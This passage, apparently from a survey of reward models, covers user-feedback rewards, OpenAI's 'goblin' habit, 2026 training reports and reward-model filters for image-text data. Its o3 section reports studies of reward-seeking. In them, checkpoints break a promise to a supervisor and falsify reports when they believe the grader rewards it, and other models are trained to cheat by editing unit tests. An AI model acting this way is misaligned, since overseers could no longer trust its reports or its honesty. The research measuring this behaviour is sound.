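OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the update without the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown.

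### A controlled test of users' reactions

Meta ran an experiment with a control group, which the GPT-4o account lacks. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier on a million messages to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted hearts. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons.

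The researchers assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one user can send many. The larger gain is much clearer, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

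Users often add a heart when a conversation ends. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The policy with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye too early, and in some conversations it did so at every turn. Both policies trained on hearts also became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The classifier seemed poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

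Yet the classifier predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The trained policies also received more hearts, as predicted. But hearts are an incomplete measure of a good answer. Simulations with a gold reward model leave out this gap between the labels and what people want. The experiment measures the gap only roughly, since the helpfulness scores come from another reward model and not from people.

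### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder fault. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered.

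Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This concentration could have come from the instructions for Nerdy, which asked for playful language, rather than from the reward. OpenAI therefore compared answers with and without creature words that the policy had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That is good evidence of a bias, but OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets there were or how much the scores differed.

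The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Even so, as creature words became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training one can change the other. OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop through reused training data:

1. The reward favors playful answers, and some of them mention goblins.
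2. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the policy's new samples contain more goblins.
3. Developers reuse some of these samples as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model trained on those examples becomes more likely to mention goblins, and its own samples can go back into the data.

After the third step, the habit can persist without the reward that started it. This could explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with these words. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Rejection sampling carries the same risk, because it turns the answers a reward model scores highest into training examples.

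OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its programming tool.

The loop is plausible, but OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward or without the reused samples. Creature words would also have risen proportionally with and without the Nerdy instructions if some other change had made them more common everywhere. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a standard reward model trained on human preferences or from something else, such as a language model following written criteria. The case still shows how a narrow reward can affect a whole product.

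### Whether o3 learned to side with its grader

A policy can learn to mention goblins without any notion of a reward. A more capable model might instead work out what earns a high score from its grader, such as a reward model or a set of unit tests, and aim for that. This tendency is known as reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether it grew during the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems.

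*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives a simple example in which a user asked a late training checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Such prompts are an unreliable test because models may recognize them as one. In another case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed through fine-tuning:

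1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world. In this world, the grader rewards one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
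3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each copy used a given style.

For a style f, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that weighted both parties equally would have a gap near zero, regardless of its own tendency to use the style.

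The two parties' preferences must conflict because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early trial, the researchers used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European Union law required a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model told only what the grader wants might likewise infer that users want the same thing, and its compliance would then be weak evidence of reward-seeking.

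The main experiment used three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing every pairing in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's advantage was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

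The team then replaced style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
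|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. The opposite belief had a large effect. It made the model keep its word in most cases, although its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. The model's honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

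To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. For one coding style, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

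The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe o3 as released. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and late checkpoints might simply recall the documents better. The researchers examined several such explanations and found that none was enough to explain the results. The gaps between other parties also changed little, which is evidence against a general increase in recall.

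The run focused on capabilities, and the grader in the documents graded code automatically, so the experiment doesn't establish that training on human preferences has the same effect. If it does, a high score from a reward model could come from a policy that aims to satisfy the grader or from one that aims to help the user, since the two can give the same answers as long as their goals agree.

### The rewards developers now report using

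Technical reports from 2026 describe combining verifiable rewards with learned ones, which now often come from a generative reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the learned rewards in unusual detail. Beam, from the company Reflection, is an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters.

Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human labels on the answers that its latest checkpoints and other companies' models gave to 200 to 300 prompts. Annotators rated each answer on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and compared it with a fixed alternative. The company used these labels to calibrate two judges: a generative reward model for training and a separate judge for evaluation. Coverage mattered most to annotators for early checkpoints, but focus gained importance as the model improved, so a judge calibrated only once would have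 become outdated.

Five annotators labeled each pair, and Reflection averaged the three ratings that agreed most. This removes careless ratings, but also minority views. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 would give a label of 4.7, although the average of all five is 3.2 and two annotators strongly disliked the answer.

During training, the reward model rated each of the policy's answers against a fixed answer from another model on a five-level scale, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored. Scoring answers separately had worked less well because the scores within a group were too close together. Reflection also subtracted a penalty for length because the reward model rated longer answers higher.

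In the first version of this recipe, scores from the evaluation judge peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, a pattern researchers had already produced with simulated annotators. A second version stopped improving early. Reflection then switched to stronger judges and comparison answers and corrected the rewards that the policy was exploiting, and the final version improved throughout training. The evaluation judge predicted that the finished model would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a competing open model, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. The match is encouraging but covers only one pair of models. If raters made 300 comparisons, for example, chance alone would typically move the human figure by about 3 points.

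Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added two graders to penalize this and similar habits, weighting each by how well its verdicts matched human labels. For factual questions, an early reward distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, and the policy learned to exploit the judge's reliance on wording. The replacement reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

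For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces scalar reward models with a generative one that follows rubrics. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations and produces robust scores, but it gives no figures alongside the claim. A policy that judges its own answers may also overlook the same error both when answering and when judging.

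NVIDIA still collects new preference data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it trained the alignment teacher mainly by RLHF with a generative reward model, and averaged scores on separate criteria instead of asking for one overall score. It also compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, not with the policy's other answers as it had before. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also compares answers with a fixed reference, using a generative reward model trained on preference pairs with much the same logistic loss as a scalar reward model. Answers with invented citations or overconfident claims get a reward of zero.

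Scalar reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3, with a length penalty and no new human labels. It takes 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset but not their preference labels. The Skywork model is one of the two reward models that Puri and Prakash corrupted with pairs of bad advice.

These descriptions are seldom complete enough to compare the methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often only partly document their use of rubric-like criteria. Even a detailed report can leave the source of an improvement unclear. When Reflection made the reasoning in Beam's supervised fine-tuning examples more concise, the model's starting score didn't change, but the model improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning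 recipe. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek attributes essentially all of that model's gains to better training data and environments. Outsiders could test this only by training versions of the model without those changes.

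## Reward models as filters for image-text training data

In rejection sampling, a reward model picks training examples from answers that a language model has just written. A reward model can also pick from examples that already exist. In *Filter & Align*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of image captions, used it to discard most of a large web collection of captioned images, and trained vision-language models on the rest.

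### Images and captions from the web

A vision-language model learns how images relate to text from pairs of images and text. Developers collect most pairs by crawling web pages and saving each picture with its alt text, the description a page's author can attach to an image. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for ways of selecting such data, provides 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Few of the people who wrote this text intended it for training, so a photograph of a red bicycle may come with a careful description, a shop's slogan or a file name.

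OpenAI's CLIP learned from web pairs, and it is also the usual tool for cleaning them. One of its two encoders turns an image into a list of numbers u, and the other turns a text into a list v. Training pushes u and v together when the image and text belong together, and apart when they don't. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CLIP score = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

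To filter a collection, developers keep either the pairs that score above a threshold, such as 0.3, or a fixed share of the highest-scoring pairs. LAION, one of the first public web-scale image-text datasets, was built this way, according to *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023).

The BLIP score is the same cosine, computed with BLIP, a later vision-language model. Filters of this type did well in a 2023 contest built on DataComp. One entry, *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023), kept the highest-scoring 35% of pairs under a version of BLIP-2 adapted to COCO, and beat the organizers' baselines. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, each with five human-written captions.

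Similarity scores reflect patterns in the scoring model's training data. If many shops put the words "free shipping" beside pictures of shoes, CLIP can learn to associate the two and score such pairs highly. Text inside an image causes a similar problem. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), another contest entry, cites work showing that images full of text can make poor training pairs, especially when that text overlaps with the caption. But discarding all of them would remove examples that could teach a model to read signs. *Sieve* reports that CLIP scores some bad pairs high and some good ones low, and attributes these errors to CLIP's noisy training data. The problem is common because, as Wu, Zhong and colleagues point out in *DOSE*, developers usually train filters on the same data the filters have to screen.

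Fang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training CLIP models on 10 million pairs from CC12M, a fairly clean web collection, and replacing a growing share of those pairs with unfiltered ones. Each model then filtered 128 million web pairs, and the researchers trained a new model on its selection. As the share of unfiltered pairs grew, the filters' own accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognizing what a photograph shows, declined steadily. But their value as filters collapsed with even a small share of unfiltered pairs, leaving their selections only slightly better than no filtering.

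This supports the premise of *Filter & Align* that a filter needs clean training data. It also means developers can't choose a filter by its performance on other tasks. One model in the study scored 30% lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP but selected equally good data. *The Devil is in the Details* also found that a model stronger than CLIP was no better as a filter.

### From ranked captions to a filter

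Zhang and colleagues made their clean data by hand, on a small scale:

1. They took 1,000 COCO images, spread evenly over its 80 categories of objects, and gathered 8 to 10 captions for each. Some were COCO's own, some came from BLIP, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and annotators wrote others from scratch.
2. Trained labelers compared captions of the same image on four criteria. An accurate caption does not contradict the image or invent anything. A complete one mentions the main objects, and a vivid one describes their number, appearance and actions. The last criterion, context, covers the background and the atmosphere.
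3. The researchers turned the judgments into rankings and the rankings into pairs of captions. Eight captions give at most 28 pairs and ten give 45, so the whole dataset, called COCO-HF, has at most 28,000 to 45,000.
4. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model is a copy of BLIP with frozen parameters and a small trainable network on top, the scoring head, which outputs one number for an image and a caption.
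5. The reward model scored every pair in a web collection, and the researchers kept the top k%.

One COCO-HF caption for a photograph of a man on a couch mentions only a man and a woman sitting there. Another adds that the man is wearing three neckties. Both could pass as accurate, but the second is more vivid.

This method uses the reward model's scores only to select data, as in best-of-n sampling, and involves no reinforcement learning. There is no policy to update, no KL penalty, and no model generating new captions to be scored. No model can therefore learn to write captions that exploit the reward model's mistakes, but the filter can still select captions whose scores are mistakenly high. Keeping 15 million out of 128 million equally likely pairs shifts the distribution of training data by a KL divergence of log(128/15), or about 2.1 nats, slightly more than best-of-16 sampling shifts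 a language model's output distribution.

The frozen backbone weakens the claim to cleanliness, because BLIP learned largely from web data and the human rankings can change only how the scoring head weighs BLIP's features. The main text also doesn't report how often labelers agreed or how accurately the reward model predicts new rankings, so the evidence for the filter comes from the models trained on the data it selects.

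### Results with half the data

The first experiments used two web collections, CC3M with 2.8 million available pairs and CC12M with 10.4 million. The researchers selected half of each in several ways, then trained a BLIP model on each selection for 40 epochs. Training on half the pairs therefore took about half the computation.

They tested the models on three kinds of task without further training. In retrieval, the model has to find the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, in COCO and in Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. Classification uses ImageNet and a harder variant, ImageNet-A. In captioning, the model writes a description, and formulas measure how well it matches descriptions written by people. The table averages the published scores for each kind of task:

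| Pairs used for training | CC3M: retrieval | CC3M: classification | CC3M: captioning | CC12M: retrieval | CC12M: classification | CC12M: captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.7 | 19.5 | 14.4 | 59.7 | 33.5 | 24.5 |
| Random half | 39.4 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 54.1 | 31.2 | 24.4 |
| Top half by CLIP score | 37.2 | 17.5 | 14.3 | 56.4 | 36.2 | 28.9 |
| Top half by BLIP score | 44.2 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 58.1 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
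| Top half by reward model | 44.9 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 59.4 | 35.2 | 35.6 |

The reward model's clearest success is in captioning, where the half of the data it selected beat the full set by 5 points on CC3M and 11 on CC12M. In retrieval, its selections fell short of the full set by 1.8 points on CC3M and 0.3 on CC12M. CLIP score gave the best classification results on CC12M. On ImageNet alone, the model trained on CLIP score's selection reached 51.3%, versus 48.5% for the reward model's selection and 48.8% for the full set.

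The comparison with BLIP score is the most informative, because the reward model builds on BLIP. In retrieval, the reward model beat BLIP score by 0.8 points on CC3M and 1.3 on CC12M. Both margins are smaller than the average gain over other filters that Zhang and colleagues report, which is at least 1.75 points. CLIP score is a weaker baseline on CC3M, where it did worse than random selection.

Two further experiments changed the model being trained. In the first, which used a larger image encoder, the half of CC12M selected by the reward model beat the full set by 1.0 point in retrieval and 11.2 in captioning, although it scored lower on one of the four retrieval tests (66.9 against 68.4). The second trained CLIP, a different kind of model, on CC3M. The reward model kept its advantage over BLIP score in retrieval but not in classification. Its half averaged 19.8 in retrieval, compared with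 18.5 for BLIP score and 17.1 for the full set. On ImageNet it scored 15.0%, compared with 15.6% for BLIP score and 16.0% for the full set.

### The headline result

The researchers then combined CC3M, CC12M and part of LAION-400M into a pool of about 128 million pairs and filtered it much more strictly. The table gives the share of correct first choices for retrieval and CIDEr scores for captioning. CIDEr measures how much a generated caption overlaps with several human captions, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. NoCaps is a captioning test with many objects that COCO's captions don't cover.

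| Pairs used for training | COCO: finding the caption | COCO: finding the image | Flickr30k: finding the caption | Flickr30k: finding the image | Retrieval average | COCO CIDEr | NoCaps CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 128 million | 54.7 | 41.5 | 78.6 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| CLIP score, 23 million | 54.4 | 41.0 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 59.6 | – | – |
| BLIP score, 23 million | 53.7 | 40.7 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 60.4 | – | – |
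| Reward model, 23 million | 56.7 | 42.6 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 71.5 | 62.0 |
| CLIP score, 15 million | – | – | – | – | – | 50.2 | 43.4 |
| BLIP score, 15 million | – | – | – | – | – | 55.4 | 49.0 |
| Reward model, 15 million | 54.1 | 40.7 | 81.9 | 67.7 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 59.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, cutting the data from 130 million pairs to 15.5 million improved retrieval by 2.9% and captioning by 11.5%. However, the retrieval figure comes from a larger subset of 23 million pairs, with which the four retrieval scores average 2.4 points higher than with the full set. With 15 million pairs, the average is only 0.7 points higher than with the full set, and both COCO scores are lower. Discarding almost nine tenths of the pool therefore did little harm to retrieval on average, but only the larger subset clearly improved it.

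The captioning claim is better supported. The 15-million subset averages 11.0 points above the full set across all eight published measures. However, the gains stated in the text for the rival filters are wrong. They are listed as 9.0 points for CLIP score and 2.1 for BLIP score, but the published scores work out to 2.0 and 4.7. The reward model still beat BLIP score, the stronger rival, by more than 6 points.

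Zhang and colleagues suggest that retrieval needs variety, whereas captioning depends more on the quality of the text. This is plausible, since seeing many kinds of image helps a model learn to tell them apart, and good sentences help it learn to write. *Trust the Model* (2025) found a similar limit when using a small vision-language model as the filter. The filter kept 18% of the pairs, but the model trained on the full set still won more than 40% of comparisons, perhaps because filtering had removed useful variety.

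The last comparison was with Cap-Filt, BLIP's own data-cleaning method. Cap-Filt has a model write new captions for the images, then removes poor captions, both old and new. A model trained on 17.6 million pairs selected by the reward model beat one trained on Cap-Filt's 129 million pairs on all six measures. Its CIDEr score was 104.4 against 95.2 on COCO, but the lead was smaller on the NoCaps test set, at 73.3 against 72.2.

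### One image in training, many in filtering

This reward model learns from COCO-HF pairs, each containing two captions of the same image, but the filter uses it to rank captions of different images. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if every caption of one image gains the same number of points, so it doesn't determine how scores compare across images, just as it doesn't for scores across prompts.

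Suppose the reward model scores a good caption of a busy street at 4.0 and a poor one at 2.5. For a photograph of a plain mug, it scores a good caption at 1.0 and a poor one at −0.5. Both gaps are 1.5, so the two images contribute equally to the loss. A filter that keeps the two highest-scoring pairs would keep both the good and the poor caption of the street and discard the good caption of the mug. Adding 3 points to both of the mug's scores would leave the loss unchanged, but the filter would then keep the good caption of each image.

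A web image normally comes with one caption, so almost every comparison the filter makes is between different images, and training left such comparisons undetermined. If the scoring head happens to give busy scenes higher scores whatever the caption, the filter will also reduce the image variety that retrieval seems to need.

The reward model clearly beat random selection, so its scores can't be arbitrary across images. To measure the remaining error, researchers could show people two image-text pairs from the web with different images, ask which has the better caption, and check how often the reward model agrees.

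### Labels and tests from the same source

The second problem is that COCO supplied all the labeled images, many of the captions and several of the tests. A filter trained on these labels may select web captions that resemble COCO's. Models trained on those captions would do better on COCO even if the captions were no more useful for anything else. In the comparison with Cap-Filt, COCO was also part of the training pool, and the lead was much larger on COCO than on NoCaps.

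The Flickr30k and NoCaps results are only partly reassuring, because their captions, like COCO's, are plain descriptions of photographs written by people. ImageNet is less like COCO, and BLIP models trained on the reward model's selections did about as well on it as those trained on the full datasets. On ImageNet-A they did better, by 1.0 point with CC3M and 3.7 with CC12M. So the filter selected for more than similarity to COCO, but the size of its advantage probably depends on how close the test is to the labeled data.

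Other filters have the same weakness. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their best filter on the training sets of COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet. The fine-tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of models trained on the filter's selections by 5.4 points, but raised their average score across DataComp's 38 test sets by only 1.0 point. That may satisfy a developer who wants a model for everyday photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the filter recognizes quality in general.

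Length may also explain some of the captioning gain. Captions that mention more tend to score higher on completeness, vividness and context, and the example captions from the reward model's top 10% of CC3M are much longer than those from CLIP score's top 10%. One CLIP score example is "pregnant chipmunk on a log", while one from the reward model describes a figure lost in thought, the light bulbs behind him, what they symbolize and why he needs ideas. Models trained on long captions tend to write longer ones, and BLEU, one of the captioning measures, penalizes text that is shorter than the human version. The experiments do not include a filter that picks the longest captions, a comparison that would show how much of the gain comes from length.

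### Filters that grade each pair

A filter can avoid the problem of incomparable images by learning from grades instead of comparisons. A grade of 90 out of 100 is meant to have the same meaning for an image of a street as for an image of a mug. In *Finetuned Multimodal Language Models Are High-Quality Image-Text Data Filters*, Wang, Mrini and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4V grade image-text pairs from 1 to 100 on four qualities. They then fine-tuned LLaVA, an open language model that accepts images, to grade pairs itself.

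The four qualities are how well the text matches the image, how fully it describes the objects' properties, how well written it is, and how much information it adds beyond what the image shows. The last quality conflicts with the accuracy criterion in *Filter & Align*, which penalizes anything not based on the image. A caption that names the couple in a wedding photograph would score well for added information but perhaps badly for accuracy. The right standard depends on whether the trained model should only describe images or also learn facts about the world.

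The filter's grades correlated significantly with human ratings of quality, while CLIP scores did not. No single grading criterion was best for every purpose. Selecting data by how well the text matched the image worked best for retrieval, and combining that criterion with object detail gave the best average score on DataComp's medium pool.

In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Sonnet write captions for 40,000 web images at four set quality levels, so each caption's grade was known in advance. Captions at the lowest level are unrelated to the image, those at the second contain serious errors, those at the third get one property wrong, and those at the highest are correct and detailed. They also generated 40,000 longer documents that mix text and images. Their filter, UniFilter, learned to predict the quality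 level from 0 to 3. It uses a language model with only half a billion parameters and processes about 130 pairs a second, slightly more than CLIP score on the same hardware.

They tested it on DataComp's medium pool. The benchmark fixes the model, the training code and the computation, so that only the selected data differ. About a fifth of the pool had disappeared from the web, so the researchers reran the older filters on the 99.6 million pairs that remained:

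| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average over 38 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 million | 16.6 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| CLIP score | 29.6 million | 25.5 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Data filtering network, public version | 15.0 million | 26.7 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Data filtering network, best version | 15.0 million | 34.4 | 25.9 | 34.5 |
| UniFilter | 29.9 million | 29.8 | 27.9 | 34.3 |
| Chosen by UniFilter or the best network | 26.9 million | 31.3 | 27.6 | 35.0 |

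Nearly all of these filters do much better than no filtering, and the best beat CLIP score by about 3 points. The best data filtering network was first trained on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, so human judgment can enter a filter without preference comparisons. It was also fine-tuned on ImageNet, which may explain its large lead there. Zhang and colleagues did not run this benchmark, so these filters can't be compared directly with theirs.

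The ranking of the filters depends on the model being trained. Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained language models that accept images, and tested them with questions about pictures. Models trained on UniFilter's selection scored 31.3% on average, compared with 28.7% for the best network's selection and between 27.4% and 30.4% for selections by the four grades of the 2024 filter. For questions that require reading text in the picture, selecting by the grade for good writing worked best. In another experiment, with mixed documents, a network-based filter did slightly better on VQA-v2, a test built from COCO images. The researchers attributed this to the network's own training on COCO.

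### A closer successor in medicine

The design closest to *Filter & Align* comes from medical imaging. In *RefineNet*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues filtered 1.6 million image-text pairs from PMC-OA, a collection of figures from medical papers. Software had split many of these figures into parts and sometimes attached the wrong caption. In one example, a CT scan is paired with a description of a genetic mutation.

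The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade 10,990 image-text samples for image quality, text quality and the match between them, and added CLIP score as a fourth criterion. About a tenth of the samples had deliberate faults, such as shuffled words. The researchers turned the grades into 4.85 million comparisons between samples with different images, and used these to train a scoring head on a frozen medical CLIP model. They used the same loss with a margin that Meta used for Llama 2.

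Because the comparisons link different images, the constant can no longer vary from image to image. This corrects the mismatch in *Filter & Align*, but it uses grades from a language model instead of human rankings.

CLIP models trained on the best half of PMC-OA outperformed models trained on all of it. They placed the right caption among their first ten choices 53.4% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the full set and 48.8% for a half selected by CLIP score. With only a quarter of the data, the figure fell to 38.9%.

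The researchers also varied the criteria behind the labels. With all four criteria, the average retrieval score over both directions was 52.1. With only CLIP score it was 49.3, and with only the three Gemini grades it was 44.2, about the same as for the unfiltered data. The grades therefore helped retrieval only when combined with CLIP score, the measure they were meant to improve on. In classification, however, the three grades alone did slightly better than CLIP score alone.

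### Reward models for generated images

Most reward models for images are instead meant to improve image generators. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 136,892 comparisons of generated images. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts from real users. The text stays the same and the images differ, which is the reverse of COCO-HF. Their reward model also builds on BLIP, but they froze only 70% of the layers.

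ImageReward agreed with people on 65.1% of test comparisons, compared with 57.8% for BLIP score, 54.8% for CLIP score and 50% for guessing. Two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement on that task. These results are direct evidence that a model trained on preferences predicts people's choices better than the similarity score it starts from, a claim that *Filter & Align* does not test.

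The study also compared ways of using the scores to improve the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one, the researchers fine-tuned it on a dataset in which low-scoring images were labeled as weird. People preferred the result to the original in 55.2% of comparisons. Training it directly on the reward did better, at 58.8%. In a third, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own highest-scoring images, and its win rate fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Zhang and colleagues instead filtered a fixed dataset, which avoids repeated selection from a model's own output.

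*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made the score easier to inspect. A vision-language model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. Logistic regression on human comparisons sets the weights, much as in the rubric that Gaebler and colleagues built for language models. On one set of comparisons, VisionReward matched human preferences 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and over 83% for two other reward models.

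VisionReward also selects data, but the data are preference pairs for DPO. VisionReward found that choosing pairs by overall score made a generator better in some respects and worse in others, so it kept a pair only if one image was at least as good as the other on every dimension.

Reward models can also score text about images. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained one first on text-only preferences, because comparisons involving images are scarce, and then on answers to questions about pictures. They used it for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, not for choosing training data.

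### Choosing a reward model for curation

A team that wants to filter images with an existing reward model has to decide which one to trust. Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, tested four of them before curating training data about Southeast Asia. They took 500 pairs of images that people had rated, and counted how often each reward model gave the higher score to the image with the higher human rating:

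| Reward model | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| VisionReward | 46.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% |
| ImageReward | 39.4% |
| HPSv2 | 38.4% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, and over 500 guesses its score would rarely differ from 50% by more than 4 or 5 points. All four models scored below 50%, two of them by a wide margin. This measure counts ties as misses, which may explain some of the shortfall for models that give coarse grades. ImageReward outputs a continuous number, so ties are unlikely to explain its result. The images may differ too much from its training images, or people in the region may value different things. The pairs also seem to have been drawn at random from the whole collection. If so, the reward models had to compare images with different texts, and ImageReward's training does not put scores for different texts on a common scale.

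The team chose UnifiedReward, which agreed slightly less often than VisionReward but could process large collections faster. They kept images that scored 3 or more. Given the 44.2%, this threshold may have removed many images that people in the region would have rated highly.

The final model improved, but the experiments do not show whether the filter helped. Fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 on the curated data lowered its average on regional tests from 56.3 to 42.2. Blending the fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's, at a weight of 10%, raised the average to 63.8. The data curation experiments varied which datasets went into training but did not compare results with and without the reward threshold.

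ImageReward was also a poor filter for medical images. In the RefineNet experiments, models trained on data selected by ImageReward did worse in every retrieval test than models trained on data selected by CLIP score, whether the filter kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the data. ImageReward had learned from pictures generated from users' prompts, where people care about beauty and well-formed hands, and those preferences need not help it judge whether a caption fits a biopsy image.

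### Whether the human rankings made the difference

*Filter & Align* shows that a scoring head trained on COCO-HF can select better captioning data than BLIP's similarity score, but not that the human rankings are the reason. COCO-HF also supplied clean images, well-written captions and examples of faulty ones, and a filter could learn from these without the rankings. The most useful control would keep the same images, captions and frozen backbone but take the rankings from a language model. Another would fine-tune BLIP on the good captions and filter by the fine-tuned model's similarity score.

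Later work makes the first control more urgent. The 2024 and 2025 filters described here learned mostly from grades or captions that language models produced, and the best of them match a network trained on hundreds of millions of human-checked pairs. People's preferences may still matter where language models judge poorly, as the results from Southeast Asia suggest.

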